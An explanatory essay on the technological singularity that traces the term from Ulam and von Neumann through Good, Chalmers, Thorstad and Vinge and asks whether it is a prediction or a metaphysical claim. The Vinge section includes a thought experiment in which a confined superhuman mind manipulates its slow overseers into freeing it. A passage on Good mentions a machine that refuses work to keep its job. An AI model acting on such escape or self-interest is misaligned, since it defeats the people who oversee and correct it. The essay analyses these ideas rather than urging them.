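# The technological singularity: what the term means, and whether it is a prediction or a metaphysical claim

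## What does the word "singularity" mean, and where did it come from?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical event in which technology, usually in the form of machines more intelligent than people, causes a break in human history. The word comes from mathematics and physics. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam applied it to technological progress in 1958, and Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, made it popular, mainly through a 1993 essay. Writers have since used it for several different claims: that machines will pass some level of ability, that growth will accelerate uncontrollably, that nobody can know the future beyond a certain point, that history must lead to a singularity, or that the universe is moving towards mind. In 2026 Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI both said that the singularity had arrived.

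### The mathematical sense

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function has no value or stops behaving smoothly. The usual example is the function 1/(t₀ − t), where t is the present time and t₀ is a fixed future date. Suppose t₀ is 1 January 2050 and time is measured in years. Ten years before that date, the function equals 0.1. One year before, it equals 1; a month before, about 12; and a day before, about 365. Each halving of the remaining time doubles the value, so the function exceeds any given number before the date arrives. At t₀, the denominator is zero, so the function has no value.

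The physicist Richard Jones points out in *On Singularities, mathematical and metaphorical* that exponential growth, such as engineers making a machine 20% better every year, gives a finite value on every date. A singularity requires the yearly percentage itself to keep rising.

Some mathematical singularities involve no infinity. The graph of |t|, the size of t without its sign, has a sharp corner at zero, where its height is finite but its slope is undefined. Vinge later gave this weaker sense as a reason for the name. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) described a mathematical singularity as a place "where some regularity property is lost" and added that nothing need become infinite there. That no real quantity can become infinite is therefore a good objection to some uses of the word, but not to Vinge's.

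### The physical sense

Most readers know the word from black holes, regions of space from which nothing, not even light, can escape. A black hole's singularity and its event horizon are different things.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009) describes a singularity as a breakdown of space and time. The most widely accepted test for one is whether some path through spacetime ends abruptly. A traveller on such a path would experience only a finite amount of time, and the path could not be extended, even in principle. Because the geometry breaks down at a singularity, physicists have trouble treating it as a thing with a location.

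Many physicists doubt that singularities exist in nature and take them as a sign that general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, is incomplete. As a precedent, an essay from the Institute for Advanced Study describes an early model of the atom that contained singularities. Nobody took them for a realistic prediction, and over a few decades physicists replaced the model with quantum theory, which doesn't need them. Jones gives another example from polymer physics. Sam Edwards described long chain molecules as if they wiggled at every scale, however small, and the equations produced infinities. This didn't worry Edwards, because the chains consist of atoms and don't wiggle at smaller scales than that. Other physicists are more hopeful and expect to find new phenomena where the present theory fails.

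The event horizon is the boundary of the black hole, the surface beyond which nothing can return. For a black hole with the mass of the sun, it would lie about three kilometres from the centre. If a traveller falls in while flashing a lamp at every tick of her watch, an observer at a safe distance receives the flashes at longer and longer intervals, and never receives the one she sends as she crosses the horizon. The traveller notices nothing unusual as she crosses. No measurement she could make there would tell her where the horizon is, because its position depends on the black hole's whole future, including what falls in later. Once inside, she cannot avoid the singularity, just as she cannot avoid moving forward in time.

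Physicists were slow to distinguish a black hole's horizon from its singularity. In the original equations for a black hole, one quantity becomes infinite at the horizon. The online textbook LibreTexts explains that this infinity came from the choice of coordinates, much as a world map can go wrong at the poles even though the ground there is ordinary. A better set of coordinates, complete by 1958, removed it. The textbook adds that a traveller may die before reaching the horizon, because gravity can pull her apart outside it.

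Writers on technology still confuse a black hole's singularity with its event horizon. In *What is a singularity?* (2014), the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder quotes a claim that we cannot see past the technological singularity "just as we cannot see beyond a black hole's event horizon". She replies that there is no singularity at the horizon and that prediction does not fail there, since anyone who jumps in will see what is inside before dying. *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a sceptical post from CITP, a technology-policy centre at Princeton, also describes the common picture of the singularity as "a cultural event horizon".

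The singularity and event horizon metaphors differ in what would count as evidence. The known rules stop working near a singularity, and someone there should be able to tell. People crossing an event horizon notice nothing, and the only change is that they cannot go back. If the metaphor is taken strictly, no observation made at the time could check the claim that humanity has just crossed an event horizon.

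### Ulam's report of a conversation

The earliest known use of "singularity" for technological change is in an obituary of John von Neumann, a mathematician who worked on the design of early computers. Ulam, his friend for 25 years, wrote it for the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society*. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalls a conversation about "the ever accelerating progress of technology" and changes in the way people live. Ulam writes that these changes seem to be leading towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", and that after it "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue".

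Ulam is paraphrasing von Neumann in this sentence, though many later writers have attributed the words to von Neumann himself. The sentence has no quotation marks, whereas the one just before it directly quotes von Neumann on the chance that humanity may lose interest in science. Ulam gives no date for the conversation and does not say which of them came up with "singularity". The correspondence of Oppenheimer and Ulam (1958) includes an earlier draft, which Ulam sent on 30 December 1957 to Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed the Institute for Advanced Study. Ulam called the draft "written in haste", but it contains the same sentence word for word, and Oppenheimer answered that he would not change a word of the article. Von Neumann had been dead for most of a year when Ulam sent the draft, so the phrase rests on Ulam's memory of their conversation.

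"Essential singularity" is also a mathematical term that both men would have known. It means an isolated singular point of a function of complex numbers that is neither removable (a gap that one well-chosen value would fill) nor a pole (a point like t₀ above, where the function grows without limit). Arbitrarily close to an essential singularity, the function takes every complex value, with at most one exception, infinitely many times.

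Hossenfelder takes the phrase in this technical sense and concludes that von Neumann meant a breakdown of predictability, since knowing the function near such a point does not let anyone extend it through the point. The next page of the obituary offers a little support for this. Ulam says there that von Neumann's knowledge of history shaped his forecasts through "a sort of analytic continuation", the mathematical term for extending a function beyond the region where it is already known. But Ulam does not connect the two remarks, and "essential" may be just an ordinary adjective. The wording also counts against Hossenfelder's reading, because Ulam writes that human affairs could not go on as we know them, without saying whether anybody could foresee what would replace them.

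The sentence is about technology in general and its effect on how people live, and it does not mention intelligent machines. Ulam discusses von Neumann's work on computing, automata and the nervous system three pages later, but does not link it to the singularity. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, remarks that von Neumann seems to be thinking of "normal progress", whereas Vinge sees the creation of superhuman intellect as the essence of the singularity.

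Von Neumann's own writing from the period fits this. In *Can we survive technology?*, an essay for *Fortune* magazine, von Neumann (1955) argued that accelerating technology was running into the finite size of the earth. Human reaction times and habits hardly change, so people had used faster machines and communications mainly to do things on a larger scale, and less to do the same things in less time. Armies, markets and states grew to match. That expansion had worked as a safety valve, but by the 1950s there was little room left for it. Nuclear weapons were the clearest example, and von Neumann expected existing nations soon to be as unstable in war as a country the size of Manhattan would have been in 1900. In a later passage, reproduced in the post *John von Neumann on how to safely progress with technology*, he blames the crisis on the speed of progress and its "probable further acceleration".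 If this is what the two friends were discussing, their singularity was a crisis of weapons, energy and political scale.

### Superintelligence and recursive self-improvement

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at designing machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Vinge later joined this idea to the word "singularity".

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect far beyond the best human minds in practically every field, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. He leaves open how anyone would build one. A chess program that beats every human player is not a superintelligence, because it can only play chess.

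Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help to make better AI systems, which then do the same. Definitions differ on how much of the work AI must do. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) defines it as an AI system designing and creating a better one, which then does the same. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a paper on the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, requires only that AI speeds up its own research and development and that the improved systems then speed it up further. A company whose human researchers rely on AI to build each new model could meet this looser definition but not Conitzer's. Conitzer adds that the idea was abstract and futuristic until recently, but that current systems' skill at programming, mathematics and research has made it plausible.

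The same paper lists three ways the improvement could happen: better code and designs (including chip designs), better data, and large groups of AI systems that divide up the work. A footnote adds that "self" has no philosophical weight here. The word means only that the process feeds back into itself, not that the machine has a self.

Superintelligence is a level of ability and recursive self-improvement is a way of getting better, so either could occur without the other. AI systems might improve one another for years but stop improving well before they reach superintelligence. Human researchers could in principle build a superintelligence without help from AI.

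### Three kinds of claim

People who say a singularity is coming may be making any of three kinds of claim, and evidence bears on each differently.

One use of the word is to predict a capability threshold, a stated level of machine ability that somebody could observe and date. An invented example is "By the end of 2035, a machine will beat the best human specialists in fifty examinations that a jury has already written and sealed." This prediction will be proved right or wrong by the end of 2035.

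An epistemic claim is about what people can know, in this case about the future. An example is "Nobody alive today can foresee how people will live twenty years after such machines arrive." Evidence can count against this claim, though less clearly. If someone wrote down detailed forecasts now and most of them came true, that would seriously undermine it. Many failed forecasts would support it only weakly, because the forecasters may just have been bad at forecasting.

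A metaphysical claim is about what must be so, or about the basic nature of mind or the universe. An example is "Matter has always been on its way to becoming mind, and thinking machines are the next stage." No dated observation would settle this claim, because a person could believe it just as firmly whether machines passed the fifty examinations in 2035 or had still not passed them in 2335.

Real statements seldom fit these categories neatly. In the 1955 essay, von Neumann says that the crisis will probably develop "far beyond all earlier patterns" by 1980. This is a forecast with a loose date, but it is not about the abilities of machines. He then says that nobody can tell when or how the crisis will end, which is an epistemic claim. Ulam's sentence is harder to classify because it gives no date or level of ability, and "could not continue" might be either a forecast or a claim about what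 has to happen.

Most later claims about the singularity raise the same doubt about whether they are predictions, which events could confirm or refute, or metaphysical claims that only look like predictions.

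## What did I. J. Good argue in 1965?

The usual argument for expecting a singularity comes from three sentences in I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). They appear near the start, where Good asks what an ultraintelligent machine would be worth. Most of the paper is about how the brain might store and recall meaning, and how an artificial neural network could do the same.

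### The argument and its conditions

Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better ones. Good writes that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left people far behind. He concludes that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make.

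Good's argument is missing a step, because a machine that designs better than people do may not be able to design something better than itself. Chalmers (2010) fills the gap in *The Singularity*, a philosopher's analysis of the argument, by pointing out that people built the first such machine. It is therefore no better than the best machine people can design, and because it designs better than they do, it can design a better one. Its successor can do the same, and so on.

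Even with this step added, the argument has a difficulty, because Good's definition compares the machine with one person at a time. Large teams build expensive machines, and Good expected this one to be very expensive, so it might design better than any single engineer and still do worse than the team that built it. To outdo the team, the machine would have to surpass individuals by a very wide margin, or many copies of it would have to work together.

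Good does not call the explosion a singularity. Later authors gave it that name, as Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues note in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

The idea was also older than 1965. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, quotes Alan Turing's 1951 remark that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". In the 1965 paper, Good refers readers to his own 1951 book review. *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), a lecture printed by IBM, already describes people using a machine to design a better one, and calls what follows an "explosion".

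Good's claim about the last invention holds only if the machine is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition Chalmers leaves out when he quotes the passage. The condition concerns whether people could safely leave inventing to machines. On Good's reasoning, the explosion itself would follow whether or not the machine was docile. Good also expects the machine to supply the method of control, so people would have to rely on its advice before they had any other way to control it. In his 1959 lecture, he says more bluntly that the explosion might lead to a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing is to give the machines the aim of serving people.

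The paper opens with a different claim, that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." Good takes an economist's estimate that John Maynard Keynes was worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world, and suggests valuing the machine at a million times as much, or a "megakeynes". He adds that the value could be negative, since people might become redundant. He also thinks the machine would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely and might solve problems caused by "microbes and men". These are reasons to think the machine could help people survive, but they don't show that people would die out without it.

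Good thinks it "more probable than not" that people will build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, and that it will be the last invention they need make. He doesn't repeat his earlier condition that the machine be docile. He expects it to contain a very large artificial neural network, perhaps with neurons connected by tiny radio transmitters, to learn from positive and negative reinforcement much as a child does, and to be very good with language. Good presents all this as his opinion. The century ended without such a machine, so the forecast was wrong, but his argument for an intelligence explosion doesn't depend on the date.

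Good also says that the explosion will transform society in an "unimaginable" way, and he declines to guess what design principles the later machines will use. Both remarks concern the limits of what people can foresee, and his argument does not depend on them.

### Where the threshold lies

Good's definition requires the machine to far surpass everyone at every intellectual activity, but his argument uses only one, designing machines. A machine that did this better than its makers could start the process even if it wrote bad poetry and gave poor legal advice, but excelling at everything except machine design would not be enough. In the 1959 lecture, Good comes closer to the threshold his argument requires, saying that the explosion begins once a machine is "good enough" to work on a better one.

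Chalmers points out that the process could in principle start with a system far below human level overall. That system might be able to improve itself, and each improved version might do the same, until one passed human ability. He mentions a theoretical design of this sort, Jürgen Schmidhuber's "Gödel machines", which nobody had built when he was writing. He doesn't find it obvious that any system less intelligent than people can do this in practice.

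The position of the threshold affects what counts as evidence. High scores in law, medicine and mathematics would show that a machine was approaching Good's definition, but they would be weak evidence about whether an intelligence explosion could begin. Testing that possibility would require comparing the machines that AI systems design with those that people design without AI.

### Chalmers's reconstruction

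Chalmers restates Good's argument with three levels of machine. AI is at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

1. There will be AI, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
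4. So there will be AI++, before too long.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He chose these spans to be cautious, since many advocates of the singularity expected human-level machines within decades. In 2010 he thought such machines would more likely than not exist before 2100, but said he would be surprised to see them within thirty years.

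Each line also includes the qualifier "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban, or a general lack of interest in building them. Chalmers doesn't count everything that could prevent a superintelligence as a defeater, because the argument would then show only that there will be one unless something prevents it. If machines proved unable to design better machines, that would count against the argument.

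Good had already considered one defeater, from a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. He replies that such a machine could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment. Chalmers thinks defeaters of this kind, which depend on what people or machines want, are the most likely reason an explosion wouldn't happen.

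Chalmers supports the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to copy in software, and that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people should be able to produce it faster. He supports the second by arguing that people will probably reach AI by an "extendible" method, one that they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Machine learning looks extendible because people can improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer. Copying a brain doesn't look extendible, since a more faithful copy is no more intelligent than the original, though such copies might help people find an extendible method.

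The third premise is Good's intelligence explosion. It rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which says that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a machine is 10% more intelligent than its designer, the best machine it can design is at least 10% better than the best its designer could design.

### Why better designers do not guarantee an explosion

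In Chalmers's example of how the proportionality thesis might fail, a 10% gain in one generation yields only 5% in the next and 2.5% in the one after. The table compares that case with a constant 10% gain and with an intermediate case in which the gain is 10% divided by the generation number (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on). Ability starts at 1.

| Generations | Gain stays at 10% | Gain is 10% divided by generation number | Gain halves each time |
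|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 1.25 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 1.33 | 1.21 |
| 50 | 117 | 1.56 | 1.21 |
| 100 | 13,781 | 1.67 | 1.21 |

With a constant gain, ability passes 100 times its starting value in the 49th generation and keeps growing without limit. With halving gains, it levels off at about 1.21 times its starting value. In the intermediate case, ability also grows without limit, but it takes more than 600 generations to double.

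Every machine in the table can design a better one, so Good's premise that an ultraintelligent machine "could design even better machines" is true in all three cases. But only a constant gain produces anything like an explosion. When Good says an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, he is assuming that the gains will be large enough to produce one.

The computer scientist B. V. Bowden had said on television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a person, because people can make human brains more easily "by the usual method". Good guessed in reply that if anyone could build such a machine, then for double the cost it could probably be ultraintelligent. If he was right, the first step beyond human level would be cheap, but later steps might not be.

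Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, later recast Good's argument as one about "cognitive reinvestment". In his version, machines use their intelligence to produce more intelligence, as an investor reinvests interest, and the outcome depends on the rate of return.

A fast explosion also requires the generations to get shorter. If each one takes two years, a constant 10% gain per generation multiplies ability by ten in about 48 years, which is slower than many ordinary technologies have improved. Chalmers calls the process in which generations get shorter a speed explosion and treats it separately. Suppose the speed of computers doubles every two years, and human-level machines take over designing them. After the first doubling the designers run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on.

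In a speed explosion, machines do the same thinking in less time without becoming cleverer. Machines could also become cleverer with each generation even if every generation took as long as the last. Chalmers thinks increases in speed and intelligence would work well together. In theory, the combination produces infinitely many generations within four years, though physical limits would intervene. He also thinks that if intelligence levelled off a little above the human level, machines running much faster than people could still have some of the effects of an explosion.

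### Thorstad's objections

Chalmers briefly defends the proportionality thesis with two arguments. He finds it unlikely that evolution happened to stop near the upper limit of intelligence. He also argues that small differences between designers can lead to large differences between the things they design. His example is Turing, whose abilities were only somewhat greater than an average person's, but who produced a computer, while the average person would have produced "nothing of importance". The thesis only needs to hold for one kind of system, over the number of generations needed to reach superintelligence.

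Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that this is far too little evidence for the claim that self-improving machines will become more intelligent at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He regards that claim as extraordinary and thinks it requires extraordinary evidence. The Turing example comes from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it cannot show that high returns will last. He also objects that intelligence is different from skill at design, since some of Turing's contemporaries were presumably more intelligent than he was but could not have designed a computer. And it isn't clear that the machines Turing designed had any design ability, which they would need to produce the next generation.

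Thorstad then gives reasons to expect growth to slow. One is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back, so that the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, every billion dollars of research spending (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty drugs approved by the US regulator, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but the research effort behind each doubling grew eighteen-fold. Using machines as researchers would not make the remaining ideas easier to find, because the difficulty lies in the problem itself.

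Growth may also run into bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the remaining tenth can't go faster, the whole process is only ten times as fast. Better hardware requires mines, factories and power stations, and Thorstad doesn't believe all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight. Chips also face physical limits. The transistors in the best circuits were already only about ten times as wide as an atom, and more energy passing through a chip means more heat to remove.

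His last reason is that intelligence seems to grow more slowly than the resources put into it. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling, exponential increases in computing power brought only linear improvements in performance. Exponential growth in intelligence would then require computing power to grow faster than exponentially.

The chess and Go results are weaker evidence than they look because of the scale used to measure them. Both games use Elo ratings, in which every extra 400 points multiplies the stronger player's expected odds by ten. A program that gains 100 points a year is improving linearly in Elo but exponentially in its odds against a fixed opponent. Chalmers had noticed more generally that if the argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it almost certainly fails on another, perhaps a logarithmic one. He responds by accepting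 only measures that roughly match what people ordinarily mean by intelligence. That rules out absurd scales but leaves room for disagreement about growth rates.

Thorstad also examines the argument in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom calculates a machine's rate of improvement by dividing the effort put into improving it by the problem's "recalcitrance", the effort each unit of improvement takes. To get faster-than-exponential growth, he assumes that recalcitrance falls as machines improve. He appeals to the record of computer hardware, whose capacity he says doubled every eighteen months on roughly constant effort. Thorstad replies that effort rose eighteen-fold, so the record shows recalcitrance increasing.

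### Replies to Thorstad

An explosion is still possible with diminishing returns, and Thorstad doesn't claim otherwise. It depends on whether the research done by machines grows faster than the difficulty of the problem.

Suppose that machines do all the research on their own software, so that doubling their ability doubles the research done each month, and that each doubling requires 41% more research than the one before. Then each doubling takes only about 71% as long as the last (1.41 divided by 2), so progress speeds up even though ideas are getting harder to find. If each doubling instead requires four times as much research as the one before, it takes twice as long, and progress slows down. The break-even point is when each doubling requires exactly twice as much research as the last.

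In economic models of this process, the returns to research, *r*, are the number of times software ability doubles when total research effort doubles once. *r* is 2 in the accelerating example and 0.5 in the slowing one. When *r* is above 1, progress accelerates until something else limits it.

In Thorstad's figures for chips, research effort rose eighteen-fold over 43 years, which is slightly more than four doublings. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times in that period. That is roughly five doublings of transistors for each doubling of effort, well above the break-even rate of one. So an industry can have steeply falling research productivity and still have returns high enough for a feedback loop, if its products could do its research. These figures don't show that an explosion is coming, because chips didn't do the research, and doubling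 the number of transistors doesn't make a machine twice as good at research.

Davidson and Houlden (2025) model such a loop in detail in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought. They start from the moment when AI systems can do all of AI research and development, and ask how much further better software alone could take them. The main quantities in their model are the initial speed-up from automating the research, the value of *r*, and the distance between present software and the best possible software. They also allow for diminishing returns to parallel labour, since a thousand researchers working at once achieve less than a thousand times as much as one.

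Some of Thorstad's objections apply less to this model than others. It includes diminishing returns and a ceiling, so it doesn't assume that growth continues forever. The explosion it describes is in software, so it would not have to wait for new mines and chip factories. But testing new software takes computing power, and if the supply of chips is fixed, a shortage for experiments could be the sort of bottleneck Thorstad describes. How serious the shortage would be depends on whether clever researchers can make do with fewer or smaller experiments.

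The evidence for the value of *r* is also thin. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* and an earlier paper by Eth and Davidson, which argued that such an explosion is plausible, both rely heavily on one set of estimates, by Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). Those estimates describe research done by people, so applying them to research done entirely by machines is an extrapolation, though a more specific one than comparing Turing with the average person. The Forethought work identifies which numbers would have to be measured, but it doesn't yet provide the strong evidence Thorstad asked for that growth will be sustained.

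### Is intelligence one quantity?

So far, this section has treated intelligence as a quantity that machines can have 10% more of. Many researchers believe that a general intelligence, often called *g*, underlies people's performance on many different mental tasks. Others deny that any single ability deserves the name. Even if people have *g*, machines might not, since their strengths can be very uneven. Thorstad grants general intelligence for the sake of argument because his objections are about its growth.

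People objected to the definitions from the start. In an account published by IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, one writer complained that Chalmers had refused to define AI, AI+ and AI++ in a talk. His paper does define them, but by comparison with average people, the most intelligent people and mice, which assumes that all of these belong on one scale.

Chalmers answers by restating the argument without relying on intelligence. This version needs a self-amplifying ability, which he calls G, meaning that systems with more G are proportionately better at creating systems that have it. Programming might be an example. People would have to be able to create a system with more G than they have themselves. The argument also needs a second ability, H, that people care about, such as some kind of scientific reasoning, and that rises when G rises far enough. If all this holds and there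 are no defeaters, both G and H will explode.

This removes the need for a single scale of intelligence, but it leaves a separate question of whether programming ability goes together with skill at science, at war or at making peace. Chalmers calls the extent of such correlations an open question, though he thinks a correlation is more plausible for science than for happiness. He adds that the link can be indirect, since a brilliant but unhappy programmer of machines might be able to create happy ones. An explosion in G could therefore produce machines that are vastly better at writing software but only slightly better at anything else.

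The reformulation still relies on the same assumption about returns. "Proportionately better" excludes by definition the case where each gain is half the previous one, so someone still has to show that a real ability improves proportionately.

### What kind of claim it is

Good's argument is a conditional prediction. If machines become better than their makers at designing machines, and nothing stops them from using that ability, their successors will far surpass human intelligence. The prediction depends on an empirical premise about returns, which may be true of some abilities and false of others. People could test this premise before any intelligence explosion by measuring how much each generation of AI systems improves on the last and how much research each improvement took. Steady or growing gains would support Good's argument, while shrinking gains, like those in the last column of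 the table, would be strong evidence against it.

The argument can be refuted only if its terms stay fixed. If someone defined an ultraintelligent machine as one whose successors improve without limit, the explosion would follow from the definition, whatever real machines did. Someone could also blame every slowdown on a defeater. Chalmers's definition mostly prevents this, but he admits the boundary is blurred, since a shortage of resources might count as an outside obstacle or as a sign that the machines never had the ability at all. If growth stopped because energy or computing power ran out, a defender could call the shortage a defeater, while Thorstad could say he had predicted it.

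## What did Vernor Vinge claim, and is the future beyond it unknowable?

Vernor Vinge claimed that technology will produce minds greater than human ones, and that people cannot foresee or understand what happens after that. Good had earlier called the change that would follow an intelligence explosion "unimaginable", but his argument did not depend on that point, which is half of Vinge's idea.

### From a rejected story to the NASA essay

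Vinge met the problem as a writer. In 1966 he published "Bookworm, Run!", a story about a chimpanzee given human intelligence. The obvious sequel would have been about the first person to receive the same treatment, but he never wrote it. When he once tried something similar, the magazine editor John Campbell rejected it, saying "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author can let a character think in a second what took the author a month to work out, but can't write down an idea the author is unable to have. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on how to reason about agents smarter than oneself, opens with Vinge's account of the rejection.

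Vinge first used the word "singularity" in this sense in 1982, on a panel at a conference on artificial intelligence. In January 1983 he published a short piece in the magazine *Omni*, which he calls his "first in-print fling" at the subject in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. The piece is the earliest example in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry. In it, he wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition as "impenetrable" as the tangled space and time in the middle of a black hole. He thought the prospect already troubled science-fiction writers. To set a story more than a century ahead, he wrote, they needed a nuclear war in between to hold progress back enough for the world to stay intelligible.

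Vinge's comparison is to the singularity at a black hole's centre, though later writers preferred the event horizon. He treats the creation of greater intelligence and the end of human understanding as a single event, but gives no argument here that such an intelligence must be incomprehensible.

Vinge argued the case more fully in the 1993 essay, which he wrote for a NASA symposium. He listed four routes to superhuman intelligence:

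- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks that "wake up", together with their users;
- connections between people and computers so close that the users count as superhuman;
- biological improvements to the human brain.

The first three depend largely on improvements in hardware, which had been steady for decades. Vinge extrapolated from this trend and said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

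Vinge expected a sharp break mainly because of an analogy with evolution. Animals adapt to new problems, but often no faster than natural selection allows. People can imagine what would happen if they did something, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. He thought machines that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would begin a period as different from the human past as people are from the lower animals. He called this "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Science-fiction writers, he said, noticed it first, because they "felt an opaque wall across the future". They could once put the unknowable millions of years away, with the galactic empires, but now even an interplanetary empire seemed to lie beyond the wall.

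The analogy gives a reason to expect rapid change, because if faster simulation sped up adaptation before, it may do so again. Concluding that the future would be incomprehensible requires a further assumption, that the new minds would be to people as people are to animals.

Vinge thought that he and von Neumann expected much the same thing for different reasons. In a 2001 interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, he says that von Neumann expected technology to become so advanced that the situation would be unknowable. Vinge himself expected this to happen because technology would create something smarter than people, so that "the creative impetus would not be from us". Ulam's sentence about von Neumann doesn't mention foresight, so Vinge may have read the unknowability into it. He also doubted that von Neumann's version could happen without his own. In a 2008 interview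 (Orban 2024, *Remembering Vernor Vinge*), he says that if nothing smarter than people appears, progress probably won't become too fast for people to understand. His 1993 essay describes what would happen instead as a glut of technical riches that people never properly absorb.

### Weak and strong superhumanity

Vinge distinguishes two ways of being more intelligent than a person. The simpler one, which he calls weak superhumanity, is to have an ordinary human mind that runs much faster. He illustrates it while arguing that nobody could keep a superhuman machine safely locked up. He asks the reader to imagine being confined to a house by masters who think a million times more slowly, so that one minute for them is almost two years for the prisoner. Vinge argues that over some years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them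 free.

Strong superhumanity is a difference in the quality of thought. Vinge finds it hard to describe, so he imagines a dog's mind running at very high speed and asks whether a thousand years of "doggy living" would produce any human insight. He implies that it would not, but adds that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind before speeding it up.

That qualification doesn't explain how anyone would get from weak to strong superhumanity. Max More, one of Vinge's critics, accepted that a human-level machine could easily become weakly superhuman, because people could speed it up. He doubted that strong superhumanity would follow, because human scientists already have human-level intelligence and haven't managed to raise it, and because minds that only thought faster would still have to wait for experimental results. Vinge could reply that a fast mind has more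 time to work out how to rewire itself, but then the outcome depends on how hard the rewiring is, as it does in Good's argument.

Only strong superhumanity gives much support to the idea of an unknowable future. Weak superhumanity is a human mind running faster, so if someone recorded its thoughts and played them back slowly, another person could follow each step. Vinge says that most speculation assumes the weak kind, and that thinking about the strong kind would produce better guesses about the future.

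He then guesses that strongly superhuman minds would probably communicate at many different rates, some far higher than speech or writing allows. They could copy and merge parts of themselves, and a self could grow or shrink to suit the problem at hand. He thinks the new era would not fit the classical frame of good and evil, which assumes separate, unchanging minds that exchange information slowly. People would therefore have to discard moral models as well as forecasts. Yet he also sees "glimmerings" of an ethics that would still apply, such as a rule he remembers Good proposing, which was to treat your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you. He would have no grounds for these guesses if he believed that nothing could be known about such a world.

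### Two claims in 1998

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson collected comments on the essay from thirteen people, himself included. In reply, Vinge reduced his position to two claims. One is that superhuman intelligence "appears to be a plausible eventuality" if technical progress continues for another few years. The other is that it would lead to kinds of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past".

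Vinge never says exactly how capable a machine must be to count as superhuman. In 1993 he remarked that a person with a doctorate and a good computer could probably get full marks on any existing written intelligence test, so a perfect score would not be enough to show superhuman intelligence. Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, sets a much stricter standard by describing creatures who surpass people in "every intellectual and creative dimension". A machine that excelled at science but was bad at comedy would not meet that standard, though it might well have counted as superhuman in 1993.

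The claim about progress concerns what people can know. It could be false even if superhuman machines appeared on time, because people might understand them fairly well. The world might also become incomprehensible without such machines, as Vinge took von Neumann to be saying.

Vinge accepted the term "prediction horizon" for the epistemic claim that there is a point in the future beyond which present-day people cannot foresee or understand events. He compared it to singularities in mathematical modelling, where "a smooth simple model fails and some more complicated description is necessary". This claim is weaker than it sounds, because if a more complicated description is necessary, there is something to describe, and somebody might be able to describe it. In the introduction where he told of Campbell's letter, he had also written that at the singularity "new models must be applied", which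 implies that new models exist.

The word "unknowable" can therefore mean several things. It may mean only that forecasts become less accurate. It may mean that people can't even think of the possibilities. A participant in a 1998 mailing-list discussion took Vinge to mean this, and pointed out that nobody in 1798 could have predicted what 1898 would be like, but that Benjamin Franklin had already thought of preserving people for later revival. On that reading, ordinary failures of prediction are not evidence of a horizon. "Unknowable" may also mean that people would not understand the new world even if they lived in it and somebody patiently explained it to them, as a goldfish would not understand an interview. Or it may mean that no method could give anyone before the event any knowledge of what comes after it.

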